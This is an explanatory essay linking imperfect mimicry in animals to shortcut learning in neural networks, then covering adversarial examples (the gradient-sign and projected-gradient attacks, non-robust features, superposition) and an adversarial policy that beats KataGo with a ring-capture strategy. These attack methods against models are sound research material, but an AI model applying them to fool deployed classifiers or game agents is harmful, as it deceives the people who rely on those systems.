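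The birds may also have treated the task as something other than hunting. To check, the team ran a separate test in which they replaced half the printed insects with real, dead ones. The birds opened dishes with printed flies first, then those with real flies, and left printed and real wasps until last. The birds noticed the difference between printed and real flies but still applied what they had learned.

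Another experiment tested whether a mimic gains by resembling two model species at once. Some great tits and a few blue tits learned that both the common wasp and a solitary wasp meant an empty dish, while others learned this only for the common wasp. Forms halfway between the two wasps gained no extra protection. A form's protection depended on how closely it resembled the most similar wasp that the birds had learned to avoid.

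Some forms in this experiment exaggerated the ways in which one wasp differed from the other. They lost protection as they became less like the real wasp, just as the in-between forms did, so there was no sign of a supernormal wasp. This was a limited test because the forms exaggerated the differences between two wasps, not between a wasp and a fly. The birds could also learn that the exaggerated forms had food under them.

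### The cues that birds use

Imperfect mimics can reveal which cues a receiver relies on. If a mimic copies only one trait accurately and the receiver still avoids it, the receiver must rely heavily on that trait.

In *Stimulus salience as an explanation for imperfect mimicry*, Kazemi and colleagues (2014) tested blue tits with artificial prey that differed in colour, pattern and shape. The birds first learned to tell rewarding prey from unrewarding prey. The team then offered them mimics that shared only some traits with the unrewarding kind. The birds avoided mimics that matched only in colour about as much as they avoided perfect mimics, while a matching pattern or shape gave no protection.

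The blue tits could learn each of the three traits when tested on it separately, but they learned colour fastest. When an animal could learn two cues but learns mainly the more noticeable one, psychologists say that cue overshadows the other. Once the blue tits could find the food by colour, they had little reason to learn the other two traits. A mimic with the right colour but the wrong shape would then be under little pressure to improve its shape.

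Colour also lasts in memory. In *I remember you! Multicomponent warning signals and predator memory*, great tits learned to tell apart prey that differed in both colour and pattern. Four weeks later, they did as well with colour alone as with both cues, but worse with pattern alone.

Taylor and colleagues tested how domestic chicks respond to the shape, colour, pattern and size of prey. They printed 31 combinations in which each trait matched a wasp or a fly, or fell halfway between. The 30 chicks opened every dish they saw, so the team timed how long they took to peck. The typical delay was 0.86 seconds for the fly and 1.28 seconds for the wasp. Chicks hesitated longer when the colour was closer to a wasp's, and there was some evidence that they also responded to size, although the wasp was only 2 mm shorter than the fly. Pattern and shape had weaker effects.

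A delay of less than half a second could be enough for a real fly to escape. The ranking of the cues is less certain, since it depends on how much the two insects differed in each. Starting with a fly that was already wasp-coloured would have left the chicks less to learn from colour.

The same bird can rely on different cues in different tasks. In *Multi-trait mimicry and the relative salience of individual traits*, a follow-up with blue tits, researchers tried to change how much weight the birds gave to black relative to blue, and in one version the birds weighted the two about equally. Cue use can also depend on whether a cue predicts something pleasant or unpleasant. The bumblebees in *How cognitive biases select for imperfect mimicry* ignored other cues when blue meant sugar, but not when it meant an unpleasant taste.

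Shape matters when birds tell ants from spiders. Szabó and colleagues trained great tits with photographs of eight kinds of ant, each hiding a bitter piece of mealworm, and eight ordinary spiders, each hiding a good piece. Some birds saw only black ants, while others saw black ants and black-and-reddish ones. Both groups then tended to avoid spiders with an accurate ant-like shape.

*Micaria sociabilis*, a two-coloured spider with a less ant-like shape, gained protection only from birds that had learned about two-coloured ants. Szabó and colleagues conclude that the right colour can make up for a poor shape. But their conclusion rests mainly on one of the eight mimics, and the overall difference in how the two groups treated the mimics fell short of statistical significance. Since the second group's ants varied in colour, those birds may also have learned a broader category of "ant".

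### Mantises and spiders are easier to fool

Taylor and colleagues also tested predators of flies other than birds. They used eight praying mantises, a similar number of jumping spiders and 50 crab spiders. After training these animals by prodding them with a printed wasp, they showed the mantises and jumping spiders every insect in the non-mimetic series, and each crab spider just one.

The mantises attacked every insect but waited much longer before striking one that was at least halfway to a wasp, treating the halfway form much like the wasp itself. Jumping spiders became that cautious only when the insect was 75% wasp. The results for crab spiders were less clear but seemed closer to those for mantises. All three predators were therefore as cautious with some intermediate forms as with wasps, although great tits learned to tell those forms from wasps.

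Eyesight may explain part of the difference. Jumping spiders have sharp vision and see colour better than mantises do. Movement also matters to some predators. Taylor, Davidson and colleagues recall in *How 3D-Printed Insects, Curious Birds and Clever Spiders Helped Us* that the crab spiders did not respond to the printed insects until a motor moved them.

But mistakes also had different consequences for the two animals. A great tit that chose a wasp found an empty dish, while a mantis got a firm prod. The payoff rule predicts greater caution after the harsher punishment, even if both animals can see equally well. The birds also had weeks of practice, while the mantises had six training sessions. The comparison between mantises and jumping spiders is fairer because both got the same punishment, though they may not have found it equally unpleasant.

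A hoverfly that looks like a poor imitation of a wasp to a bird may still fool a mantis. Where mantises and crab spiders kill a large share of the hoverflies, selection may stop improving the mimicry well before the hoverflies closely resemble wasps.

### The arms race and what slows it

When mimics often deceive a receiver, or do it great harm, selection favours receivers that discriminate more finely, which in turn favours better mimics. Biologists call this an evolutionary arms race. Some of the best evidence comes from cuckoos, which lay their eggs in other birds' nests. A songbird that accepts a cuckoo's egg usually loses its whole brood. In 1989 Nicholas Davies and Michael Brooke reported that species suitable as cuckoo hosts often rejected dummy eggs unlike their own, while species that cuckoos cannot use, such as those that feed their chicks on seeds, mostly accepted them. Many of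 the hosts seem to have evolved finer discrimination because cuckoos exploited them.

Receivers can also learn to make fewer mistakes within a lifetime, as Taylor and colleagues' great tits did in ten days. Those birds learned because they kept opening doubtful dishes. A bird that refuses all wasp-like insects to avoid being stung never finds out that some are edible, so it doesn't get the practice it needs to tell them apart.

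Chittka and Osorio (2007), in *Cognitive Dimensions of Predator Responses to Imperfect Mimicry*, argue that a predator may avoid anything that resembles a wasp because telling a wasp from a harmless fly takes time, and the fly can escape while the predator decides. They also suggest that predators sort prey into broad categories, which could protect mimics that look quite different from any particular wasp.

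A receiver may stop trying to tell insects apart when mistakes do little harm. In the experiment with two wasp species, the birds began with a strong preference for the non-mimetic fly but became less selective over about ten days of encountering the new forms. Taylor and colleagues suggest that there were so many similar insects that telling them apart was too hard to be worth the effort. Most of the dishes in that test contained food, so the birds could get plenty of mealworms by opening them in almost any order.

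An animal may also need to respond to the cue that deceives it. Flies that avoided everything yellow would be safe from yellow jewelled spiders but would miss many real flowers. If the spiders are rare enough, flies still benefit on average from approaching yellow things. The same may be true of toads' attraction to small moving prey, which *Epomis* larvae exploit.

The model species can evolve too. Each edible mimic that a bird eats weakens its reason to avoid wasps, so wasps would benefit from looking different from their mimics. *Modelling the evolution of warning signals and mimicry with individual-based simulations* describes a mathematical model in which warning signals can evolve in response to mimicry. A new signal is a disadvantage at first, because birds that have learned to avoid the old one may not recognise the new one as a warning.

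## How trained networks come to rely on shortcuts

Blue tits that could find food by its colour learned little about its pattern or shape. Neural networks often learn in a similar way. If one easy cue predicts most of the labels in a set of training pictures, a network picks it up early, and this slows its learning of other cues. Tests on similar pictures do not reveal the problem.

### A worked example: cows on grass

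Suppose a developer trains a network to tell cows from camels using 500 photographs of each. Of the cows, 475 stand on grass and 25 on sand. Of the camels, 475 stand on sand and 25 on grass.

Training changes the network's weights to lower a number called the loss, which measures how wrong its answers are. A common loss for each photograph is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the network gives to the right label. A network that gives both labels 50% has an average loss of 0.69. If it learns only to give "cow" 95% when there is grass and "camel" 95% when there is sand, the average falls to

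−0.95·ln(0.95) − 0.05·ln(0.05) ≈ 0.20

Answering "cow" because of the grass lowers the loss as much as answering "cow" because of the cow. Grass is also easier to detect, because it looks much the same all over the picture, while a cow's outline changes whenever the cow turns or lies down.

Learning about grass then weakens the pressure to learn anything else. A photograph's effect on the weights depends on its error, the probability the network still gives to the wrong label. At the start, the error is 0.5 for each of the 1,000 photographs, so the errors total 500. Once the network has learned about grass, they total 95 (950 × 0.05 for the ordinary photographs plus 50 × 0.95 for the exceptions). The push towards learning the animals' shapes is then only about a fifth as strong as before. Without the exceptions, it could have faded almost to nothing.

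The developer then tests the network on 200 new photographs from the same source, with the same mix of animals and backgrounds. For comparison, suppose a second network judges by shape and is right 90% of the time on any background, with errors occurring because some animals are partly hidden.

| Network's rule | Usual test: 100 cows and 100 camels | 100 cows at a beach |
|---|---|---|
| Grass means cow, sand means camel | 190 right (95%) | 0 right |
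| Judge by the animal's shape | 180 right (90%) | 90 right (90%) |

Based on the usual test, the developer would choose the network that has learned nothing about cows. A larger test from the same source would only make the 95% figure more precise.

These numbers are invented, but real networks make this kind of mistake. In their 2020 review, Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that fail to recognise a cow on a beach, and one that labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. They add that bigger collections of pictures usually still contain such coincidences. Researchers still test for the problem with Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which each type of bird usually appears against a particular background. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), an ordinary network often focused on the background of these pictures, and guiding its training with language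 shifted its focus towards the bird.

### What makes a cue easy to learn

Which cue is easiest to learn depends partly on the network's design. The network that learned the positions of stars and moons had a separate weight for every pixel. That shortcut would have been much harder to learn for a convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole image. Geirhos and colleagues add that the training data, the loss and the procedure that adjusts the weights also affect which cue is easiest, and that common versions of this procedure tend to produce simple rules.

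Networks trained on text also rely on shortcuts. The language model BERT did well on a set of questions about arguments partly because the word "not" was a clue to the right answer. When researchers removed such clues from the questions, its performance fell to chance.

Comparative psychologists call the animal version unintended cue learning. The review's example is a group of rats that seemed to tell colours apart in a maze but were smelling the paint. Their apparent skill disappeared once the experimenters controlled for smell. The story is weak evidence about rats, though, because it rests on what Nicholas Rawlins told one of the review's authors in the early 1990s and confirmed by email in 2019.

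Psychologists have better evidence for a related effect called blocking. An animal that has learned that a light predicts food sometimes fails to learn about a second signal that predicts the food equally well. The cow example suggests that this happens because the animal can already predict the food from the light, so it makes few errors from which it could learn about anything else.

### Texture and shape

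The best-known measurements of shortcuts in image networks are now old. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) showed people and networks pictures whose shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. The networks had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's matched the shape, compared with 22.1% of those from ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network.

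Texture predicted the label well in the training photographs. The team tested a version of ResNet-50 that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show most objects' outlines. It put the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 93% for the normal version. The team then repainted the photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these relied on shape 81% of the time. The design could therefore learn to use shape, but training on ordinary photographs did little to encourage it.

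The type of training also affects which cues a network uses. A classifier only needs to find differences between categories, while a generative model, which learns to produce pictures, has to capture more of what each thing looks like. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) reports that generative models rely on shape much more than classifiers do on the same test.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) later questioned the test itself in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the texture filled the background as well as the object, which may have favoured texture in the networks' answers. People answered by clicking on outline icons, which may have biased them towards shape.

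Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time. When they smoothed away texture, a ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its original accuracy. When they cut each picture into a 6 by 6 grid and shuffled the pieces, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. Shuffling leaves texture intact, so a network that relied on texture alone should have kept most of its accuracy. This network seems to have depended on small parts of shapes. Some of the drop may come from the artificial edges in shuffled pictures, which were absent from the training pictures. The weakness is not built into the ResNet-50 design, since the same design with modern training kept 62%.

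The team also found that networks trained on medical images relied more on colour, and those trained on satellite and aerial images relied more on texture. One would expect this if networks learn whichever cues are useful in their training images.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that many of the 2018 pictures are hard to recognise. With all their usual labels available, convolutional networks labelled 4% of the pictures by shape and 21% by texture. The team made clearer pictures, some showing only a shape and others only a texture. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.77 with the old pictures and 0.49 with the new ones, on a scale where 0.5 means no preference. OpenCLIP and DINOv2, two families of networks trained on much larger collections, preferred shape.

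The new score measures how well a network can use each cue when it appears alone, while the old one measures which cue the network follows when the two conflict. A network could use both equally well and still follow texture in a conflict. Even so, the 2018 figures are a poor guide to current networks.

### Shortcuts in current vision-language models

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, can rely on shortcuts in the wording of a question as well as in the image. *GridVQA-X* (2026) describes models that link a single noun, colour or shape in the question directly to a likely answer. *PragMatch* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which such models answered questions about diagrams better than chance even when the diagrams were removed.

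*CueClash* (Dan, 2026) tested whether Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash judge a scene by its three-dimensional layout or by distances in the flat image. In one scene, a pink cube is narrow enough to pass between two other objects, but it is nearer the camera, so it spans 132 pixels while the gap spans 60. All three models answered that the cube would not fit, but they answered correctly when they also received an overhead map of the scene.

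The full test covers five relations, such as whether one object is taller than another or would fit through a gap. For each, Dan chose a simple cue in the flat picture and arranged the scenes so that the cue gave the right answer exactly half the time. In scenes of medium difficulty, GPT-5.5 was right 96% of the time when the cue was right and 61% when it was wrong, a gap of 35 percentage points. Across the three models and three levels of difficulty, the gaps ranged from 18 to 37 points.

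For two of the relations, the statements with misleading cues were also harder in other ways. For example, a third object always hid the point where two objects touched. Without these relations, the gaps shrink to between 7 and 29 points. The clearest evidence comes from the questions about fitting through an opening. After Dan adjusted for several measures of difficulty, the medium-difficulty gaps on these questions were still 24 points for Opus 5.5, 56 for GPT-5.5 and 29 for Gemini.

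When given the objects' coordinates and exact definitions instead of a picture, the models were right at least 99% of the time, so they can reason about the relations. Their errors come mostly from misreading the layout in the picture. These results came from a low reasoning setting. Raising it to high increased GPT-5.5's accuracy on the misleading fit questions from 33% to 57%.

The shortcuts are less obvious in photographs because the cues usually give the right answer there. Dan used 600 photographs with questions about which of two objects is closer to a third. In about 80% of them, the object that looks closer in the flat picture is closer, and the three models scored 90% to 95% overall. On the 119 photographs where this cue was wrong, their accuracy was 19 to 48 points lower than on the others. Part of the difference may be because these photographs are harder for other reasons.

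Dan did not test people on these scenes, so it isn't clear how large a gap they would show. People don't fully correct for perspective either. A flat picture compresses depth, and the models kept some of that compression when they drew each scene from above. Opus 5.5 typically corrected about 60% of it, close to earlier estimates for people looking at real scenes. GPT-5.5 corrected almost none of it in its maps of the medium scenes.

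### Right answers from unintended rules

A model can also find a shortcut in the few examples it receives with a question. In each puzzle of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), the solver sees how some coloured grids change and must make the same change to a new one. ConceptARC is a simpler set built around basic ideas such as "inside" and "above". In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked three reasoning models to solve ConceptARC's 480 test grids and state the rule they had used. The researchers then judged whether each rule was the one the puzzle's designers intended.

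In one puzzle, the intended rule is to output the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 instead looked for the least common values, sorted them and chose the second smallest, or the only one if there was just one. This rule fits all the examples and gave the right answer, but it has nothing to do with the middle. The model could use this rule because the models received each colour as a number, while people saw the colours themselves.

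| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule, when the grid was correct |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 72% |
| People | 73% | 91% of the rules the team could classify |

Melanie Mitchell, a member of the team, summarised the result in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* as about 70% for the models and 90% for people. The figure for people leaves out 19% of their rules, which were missing or too unclear to classify. Including them would put it anywhere from 74%, about the same as for the models, to 93%, depending on how many were the intended rule, so the size of the difference is uncertain. But people also used words for objects and shapes much more often than the models did.

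In over 90% of the cases the team checked, the rule a model stated matched the grid it produced, whether or not the grid was right, which suggests that the model had used that rule. The team also replaced the numbers in the original ARC puzzles with symbols such as "?" and "&". This should make no difference to a solver that treats the numbers as arbitrary labels, but the accuracy of a later model, GPT-5.2, fell from about 79% to 65%.

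When the models received pictures instead of numbers, accuracy alone understated how well they identified the rules. For example, o3 produced the correct grid 29% of the time but stated the intended rule 40% of the time. It often identified the rule but failed to apply it, partly because it had trouble working out the size of the grid.

A larger successor gives each puzzle ten test grids, which makes it harder to succeed with a rule that works only sometimes. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, created 1,600 new puzzles and tested models that anyone can download. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one of the ten grids in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. This gap could come from rules that work on only some grids, or from random errors in applying correct rules. A model that always used the correct rule but had an independent 10% chance of error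 on each grid would solve all ten only 35% of the time.

Another experiment by the team provides better evidence that a few examples can fit more than one rule. A small network trained on three examples of each puzzle solved all ten grids in 2% of the puzzles. With 24 examples of each, it solved all ten in 58%. Extra examples rule out more accidental patterns, as photographs of cows on sand would in the earlier example, but they also give a network more practice.

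Other evidence suggests that the models learn something more general than a collection of tricks. Inside Qwen3.5-27B, puzzles that involve the same operation, such as moving or recolouring an object, produce similar patterns of activity even when the grids look quite different. Mondorf and colleagues did not alter these patterns to see whether the answers changed, so it is unclear how much the model relies on them.

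### When a shortcut is the sensible choice

A network can make the grass mistake even if it uses all its information correctly. Suppose it classifies shape correctly 90% of the time, and an animal on sand looks to it like a cow. In the 1,000 training photographs, about 23 such animals would be cows and 48 would be camels, because far more camels than cows appear on sand and the network mistakes 10% of them for cows by shape. "Camel" is therefore the better guess in the training photographs, but it is always wrong at a beach with no camels.

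When Dan placed objects at random, the flat-picture cues for four of the five relations were right 82% to 99% of the time, so relying on them would usually work. This supports the view, which Fabi and Hagendorff describe, that a mental shortcut becomes a flaw mainly when the surroundings no longer match those that shaped it. But in the photographs about distance, GPT-5.5's answers followed the flat-picture cue more closely than the correct answers did, so it relied on the cue too much even in ordinary scenes.

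Natural selection, like training, keeps whatever cues have worked, and it puts little pressure on animals to handle situations their ancestors rarely met. A toad that approaches an *Epomis* larva and a network that classifies a cow on a beach as a camel are both applying rules that usually work.

Natural selection takes account of how much each mistake matters, as in the payoff rule from the first section. Ordinary training instead treats a mistake about a cow like any other, even if someone will later use the network where that mistake is dangerous. Developers can give some mistakes more weight, but they have to decide in advance which ones matter.

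The argument that crude rules save energy doesn't apply well to trained networks either. A shortcut is easier to learn, but it saves no energy when the network runs, because an ordinary image network does the same number of calculations whether its weights detect grass or cows.

Developers can also change a network's rule much faster than evolution can change a frog's, by retraining the network on pictures that break the link between the cue and the label, but they first have to know what the cue is. Grass is easy to spot, but networks also use fine patterns that people can barely see, and someone can alter those patterns without visibly changing the picture.

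## How adversarial inputs work

A network that relies on grass to recognize cows fails when a cow happens to stand on sand. An adversarial input is one that someone found by deliberately searching for such failures. Similar searches in the board game Go have found strategies that beat programs far stronger than any human player.

### The search

Write a picture as a list of numbers x, one for each pixel, and call its right label y. The loss J(x, y) measures how wrong the network's answer is. The attacker looks for the perturbation δ that makes

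J(x + δ, y)

as large as possible while changing no pixel by more than a limit ε. Without the limit the problem would be trivial, since the attacker could replace a picture of a cow with a picture of a camel. Some attackers limit the total change instead of the change to each pixel. Others pick a particular wrong label and lower the loss for that.

The attacker uses almost the same calculation as training, but keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise the loss. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on these attacks, points out that the same property makes a network both trainable and easy to attack.

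Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a very cheap way to do this, the gradient-sign method. The gradient is the list of numbers giving the effect of each pixel on the loss, and the method uses only their signs:

δ = ε · sign(gradient of J with respect to x)

The attacker raises a pixel by ε if that increases the loss and lowers it by ε if not. This takes one gradient calculation per picture. The team used this method to change the label that GoogLeNet, an image network of the time, gave to a photograph. Each pixel value moved by 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary image file can store. A slower and stronger method, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps, recalculating the gradient after each one and cutting back any change that exceeds the limit.

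### A linear example

Suppose a classifier distinguishes dogs from cats in greyscale pictures. Each picture is 100 by 100 pixels, so the classifier has 10,000 inputs, each between 0 and 1. It multiplies each input by a weight of +0.1 or −0.1, adds up the results and outputs "dog" if the total is positive.

To turn a dog into a cat, the attacker lowers every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and raises every pixel that has a negative weight by 0.01. Each change lowers the score by only 0.001, but together they lower it by

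10,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10

A picture that scored 5 now scores −5, though no pixel has changed by more than a hundredth of its range. With the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities, the classifier's output goes from a 99.3% probability of a dog to a 99.3% probability of a cat.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the number of inputs, and just as heavily on the direction of each change. With 100 pixels instead of 10,000, the same attack would move the score by 0.1. If someone raised or lowered each of the 10,000 pixels by 0.01 at random, most of the effects would cancel out and the score would typically move by about 0.1. A network can therefore cope well with noise and still fail against an attack of the same size, so testing it on noisy pictures won't reveal the problem.

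### Are networks too linear?

A real network has many layers rather than a single sum, but small effects can add up in it much as they do in the example, because designers build networks from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this near-linearity explains why adversarial inputs work. Before 2014, researchers had suspected that networks were extremely irregular, with small pockets of error scattered among the right answers.

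"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" describes an attack on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. The attack changed each pixel by a quarter of its range, which raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. People can still read the digits after this large change because the original pixels are nearly all black or white. On all ten digits, the same attack made a deeper network misclassify 89.4% of images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

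The team then followed one picture as they increased ε. The network's scores changed linearly over long stretches, and the wrong answers continued over a wide range of ε. If adversarial inputs lay in scattered pockets, the errors would have appeared only over narrow ranges. The team also tried a network whose units respond only to inputs close to a stored pattern. It got 55.4% of the adversarial digits wrong, but its average confidence in those answers was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary digits. Such networks are hard to fool into confident errors, but they don't generalise well to new pictures.

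*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity explanation more strictly. Many networks are exactly linear within certain regions of possible inputs and change their behaviour at the boundaries. If linearity fully explained adversarial inputs, a picture and its adversarial version should lie in the same region. They did not, and the path between them crossed more boundaries than a path in a random direction.

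This rules out the strict version of the explanation. It weakens the looser version less, because a score can keep falling along the whole path even if its slope changes many times. Many small effects can add up even if each pixel's effect varies along it.

### Cues that people can't see

Adding up small effects explains how a perturbation can work, but not why training makes a network so sensitive to faint patterns. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that training produces this sensitivity because the patterns help predict the label. Training can use predictive cues whether or not people can see them.

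"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines useful, non-robust features for pictures in two categories. The label y is +1 or −1, and f(x) is the strength of a cue in picture x. The cue is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive even when an attacker chooses the worst allowed perturbation for each picture. A useful cue that fails this second test is a useful, non-robust feature.

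The dog and cat classifier can show how a cue can be both nearly perfect and very easy to reverse. Suppose that each pixel is shifted by 0.005 in the direction that raises the score in pictures of dogs, and by 0.005 the other way in pictures of cats. Suppose also that pixels vary independently between pictures, which they don't in real photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.2. A guess based on one pixel would be right about 51% of the time. But the total score averages +5 for dogs and −5 for cats, with a standard deviation of 2, so it gives the right answer more than 99% of the time. An attacker who changes each pixel by 0.01 in the opposite direction moves the average dog's score from +5 to −5, and the classifier is now wrong more than 99% of the time.

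To find out whether real pictures contain such cues, Ilyas and colleagues took photographs, chose a new label for each, and perturbed each one slightly so that an ordinary network would give it that label. They stored each picture under its new label, so a photograph that still looked like a dog might carry the label "cat". They then trained a new network from scratch on thousands of these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with the right labels.

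| Pictures used for training | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures, right labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards a fixed wrong label for each category | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small pictures in ten categories, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. The labels in the last two rows look wrong to a person, but the networks still learned from them to recognise ordinary pictures.

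The last row is the best evidence. In it, every picture of a dog might be labeled "cat", so a network that learned from the animals' visible shapes would call real dogs cats and do worse than guessing. The network's success must therefore come from patterns in the perturbations. The random-label result is a bit less convincing because the perturbations can also slightly strengthen visible cues, and Gabriel Goh found that a network could get a little accuracy from this.

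In the reverse experiment, the team made training pictures that contained mainly the cues used by a network that resists attacks. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a network that was accurate and fairly hard to fool. Vulnerability therefore depends on the training pictures as well as on the network.

The same idea can explain why a perturbation made for one network often fools another. If both learned from similar pictures, they probably picked up similar faint cues. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the mislabelled pictures, and the designs that learned more from them were also fooled more often by perturbations made for the original network. Goodfellow and colleagues would also expect some transfer, because they think different networks learn similar weights, but their explanation alone doesn't predict that a network could learn to recognise dogs from pictures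 labelled "cat".

Some adversarial inputs don't use these cues. Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fooled a network, but a new network trained on them learned nothing useful. Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial inputs may have other causes. But when an attack reverses a faint, useful cue, the network has been relying on a shortcut.

### More concepts than units

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, look for the cause in how a network stores what it has learned. A network that needs to represent more concepts than it has units can give each concept its own pattern of activity across many units and let the patterns overlap slightly. Researchers call this superposition. The overlaps normally cause little trouble because any one picture contains few of the concepts.

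An attacker can make them cause a lot. Suppose the pattern for "dog" overlaps by 0.05 with the patterns for each of 500 other concepts. If a perturbation activates each of those by 0.04, the activity for "dog" rises by

500 × 0.05 × 0.04 = 1

which might be as much as a real dog would produce. The perturbation looks like noise to people because it consists of hundreds of faint, unrelated changes.

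Gorton and Lewis tested this with small networks that had to pass 100 numbers through 20 units and then reconstruct them. Such a network packs more numbers into the same units when the numbers are usually zero, so the researchers controlled the packing by changing how often the numbers were zero. The networks became easier to attack as the packing increased, apart from one dip. Training the networks to resist attacks also reduced the packing, so packing and vulnerability affected each other.

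The evidence from ResNet18, a real image network, is less direct because nobody knows how to set its packing. Gorton and Lewis compared copies of the network that other researchers had trained to resist attacks of different strengths. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates the first one's activity using a small number of active concepts. The approximation was more accurate for the copies that were harder to fool, which suggests that those copies had less packing. In the network's last group of layers, projected gradient descent raised the number of active concepts from 126 to 351, as one would expect if attacks work by activating many concepts at once. The gradient-sign method raised it only to 128.

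Research from late 2026 questions whether superposition, the packing of unrelated concepts together, is as common in neural networks as people thought. Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October, argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, the image network behind much of the early evidence. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* describes one famous neuron that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata found that it responds to V shapes, which both contain. After design changes made InceptionV1 easier to train, without changing its size or training pictures, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none before.

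Cammarata also estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, a language model, have one main function if positive and negative activity are counted separately. In November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. Neel Nanda, who leads similar research at Google DeepMind, thinks that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of the neurons still seem to have mixed meanings.

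These findings weaken the case for Gorton and Lewis's explanation, but they don't refute it. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that mixed neurons, which respond to several concepts, can exist without superposition. Superposition can also occur without mixed neurons, because the neurons in a typical language model outnumber the dimensions of the shared channel that carries their output to later layers. Their outputs have to overlap in that channel even if each neuron has one meaning. Gorton and Lewis measured the combined output of whole groups of layers, where this overlap could occur.

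Cammarata's two versions of InceptionV1 would make a good test, because they have the same size and training pictures but one has much clearer neurons. If networks are easy to fool mainly because they pack unrelated concepts into neurons, an attacker should need noticeably larger perturbations to fool the clearer one. For now, the mislabelled pictures are better evidence than any for superposition, because they led to a surprising result in full-sized image networks. All three explanations can be partly right. A network could learn faint but useful cues, store them in overlapping patterns, and add up their effects almost linearly.

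### Beating a superhuman Go program

Go is a strong test of whether a system becomes hard to fool once it is good enough at its task. The best Go programs play far better than people do, and they train by playing against a strong opponent.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. A player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it, and wins by controlling more of the board. KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning, then examines many possible continuations. It learned mainly by playing against itself.

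Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program to beat the Go program KataGo. This adversary could only make legal moves and couldn't change KataGo's weights, but during training it could query KataGo's network for its response to any position. It played against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones, and learned only from its own moves.

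The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary had more points under the computer rules. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo did not look ahead. The team then stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

The researchers trained another adversary against the repaired program and found a much more serious weakness. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, then captures the whole ring. The table gives this adversary's results against KataGo without the repair.

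| Positions KataGo examines before each move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|
| None beyond the current one | 100% of 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% of 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% of 50 |
| 10 million | 72% of 50 |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching 10 million takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Looking further ahead helps, but not enough to be a practical defence.

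The adversary beats KataGo only by exploiting one weakness, and human amateurs can beat the adversary at Go. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

People can use the weakness too. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and an expert player, learned the method by studying the adversary's games. Playing without computer help, Pelrine then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, and also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Other players later used rings to beat several other leading Go programs. The adversary itself did much worse against programs it had not trained on, winning 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

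### Why KataGo misjudges the ring

For most of a losing game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%. The estimate often collapses only one move before KataGo loses its ring of stones, too late to save it.

To find the source of the mistake inside the network, Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by a single stone, so that a ring was complete in one and broken in the other. The network's activity was fairly similar up to layer 25, but a few groups of units in layer 26 responded very differently. When KataGo's developer, David Wu, later trained the program on ring positions, activity changed in the same units. This shows roughly where the network handles rings, but not what rule it uses.

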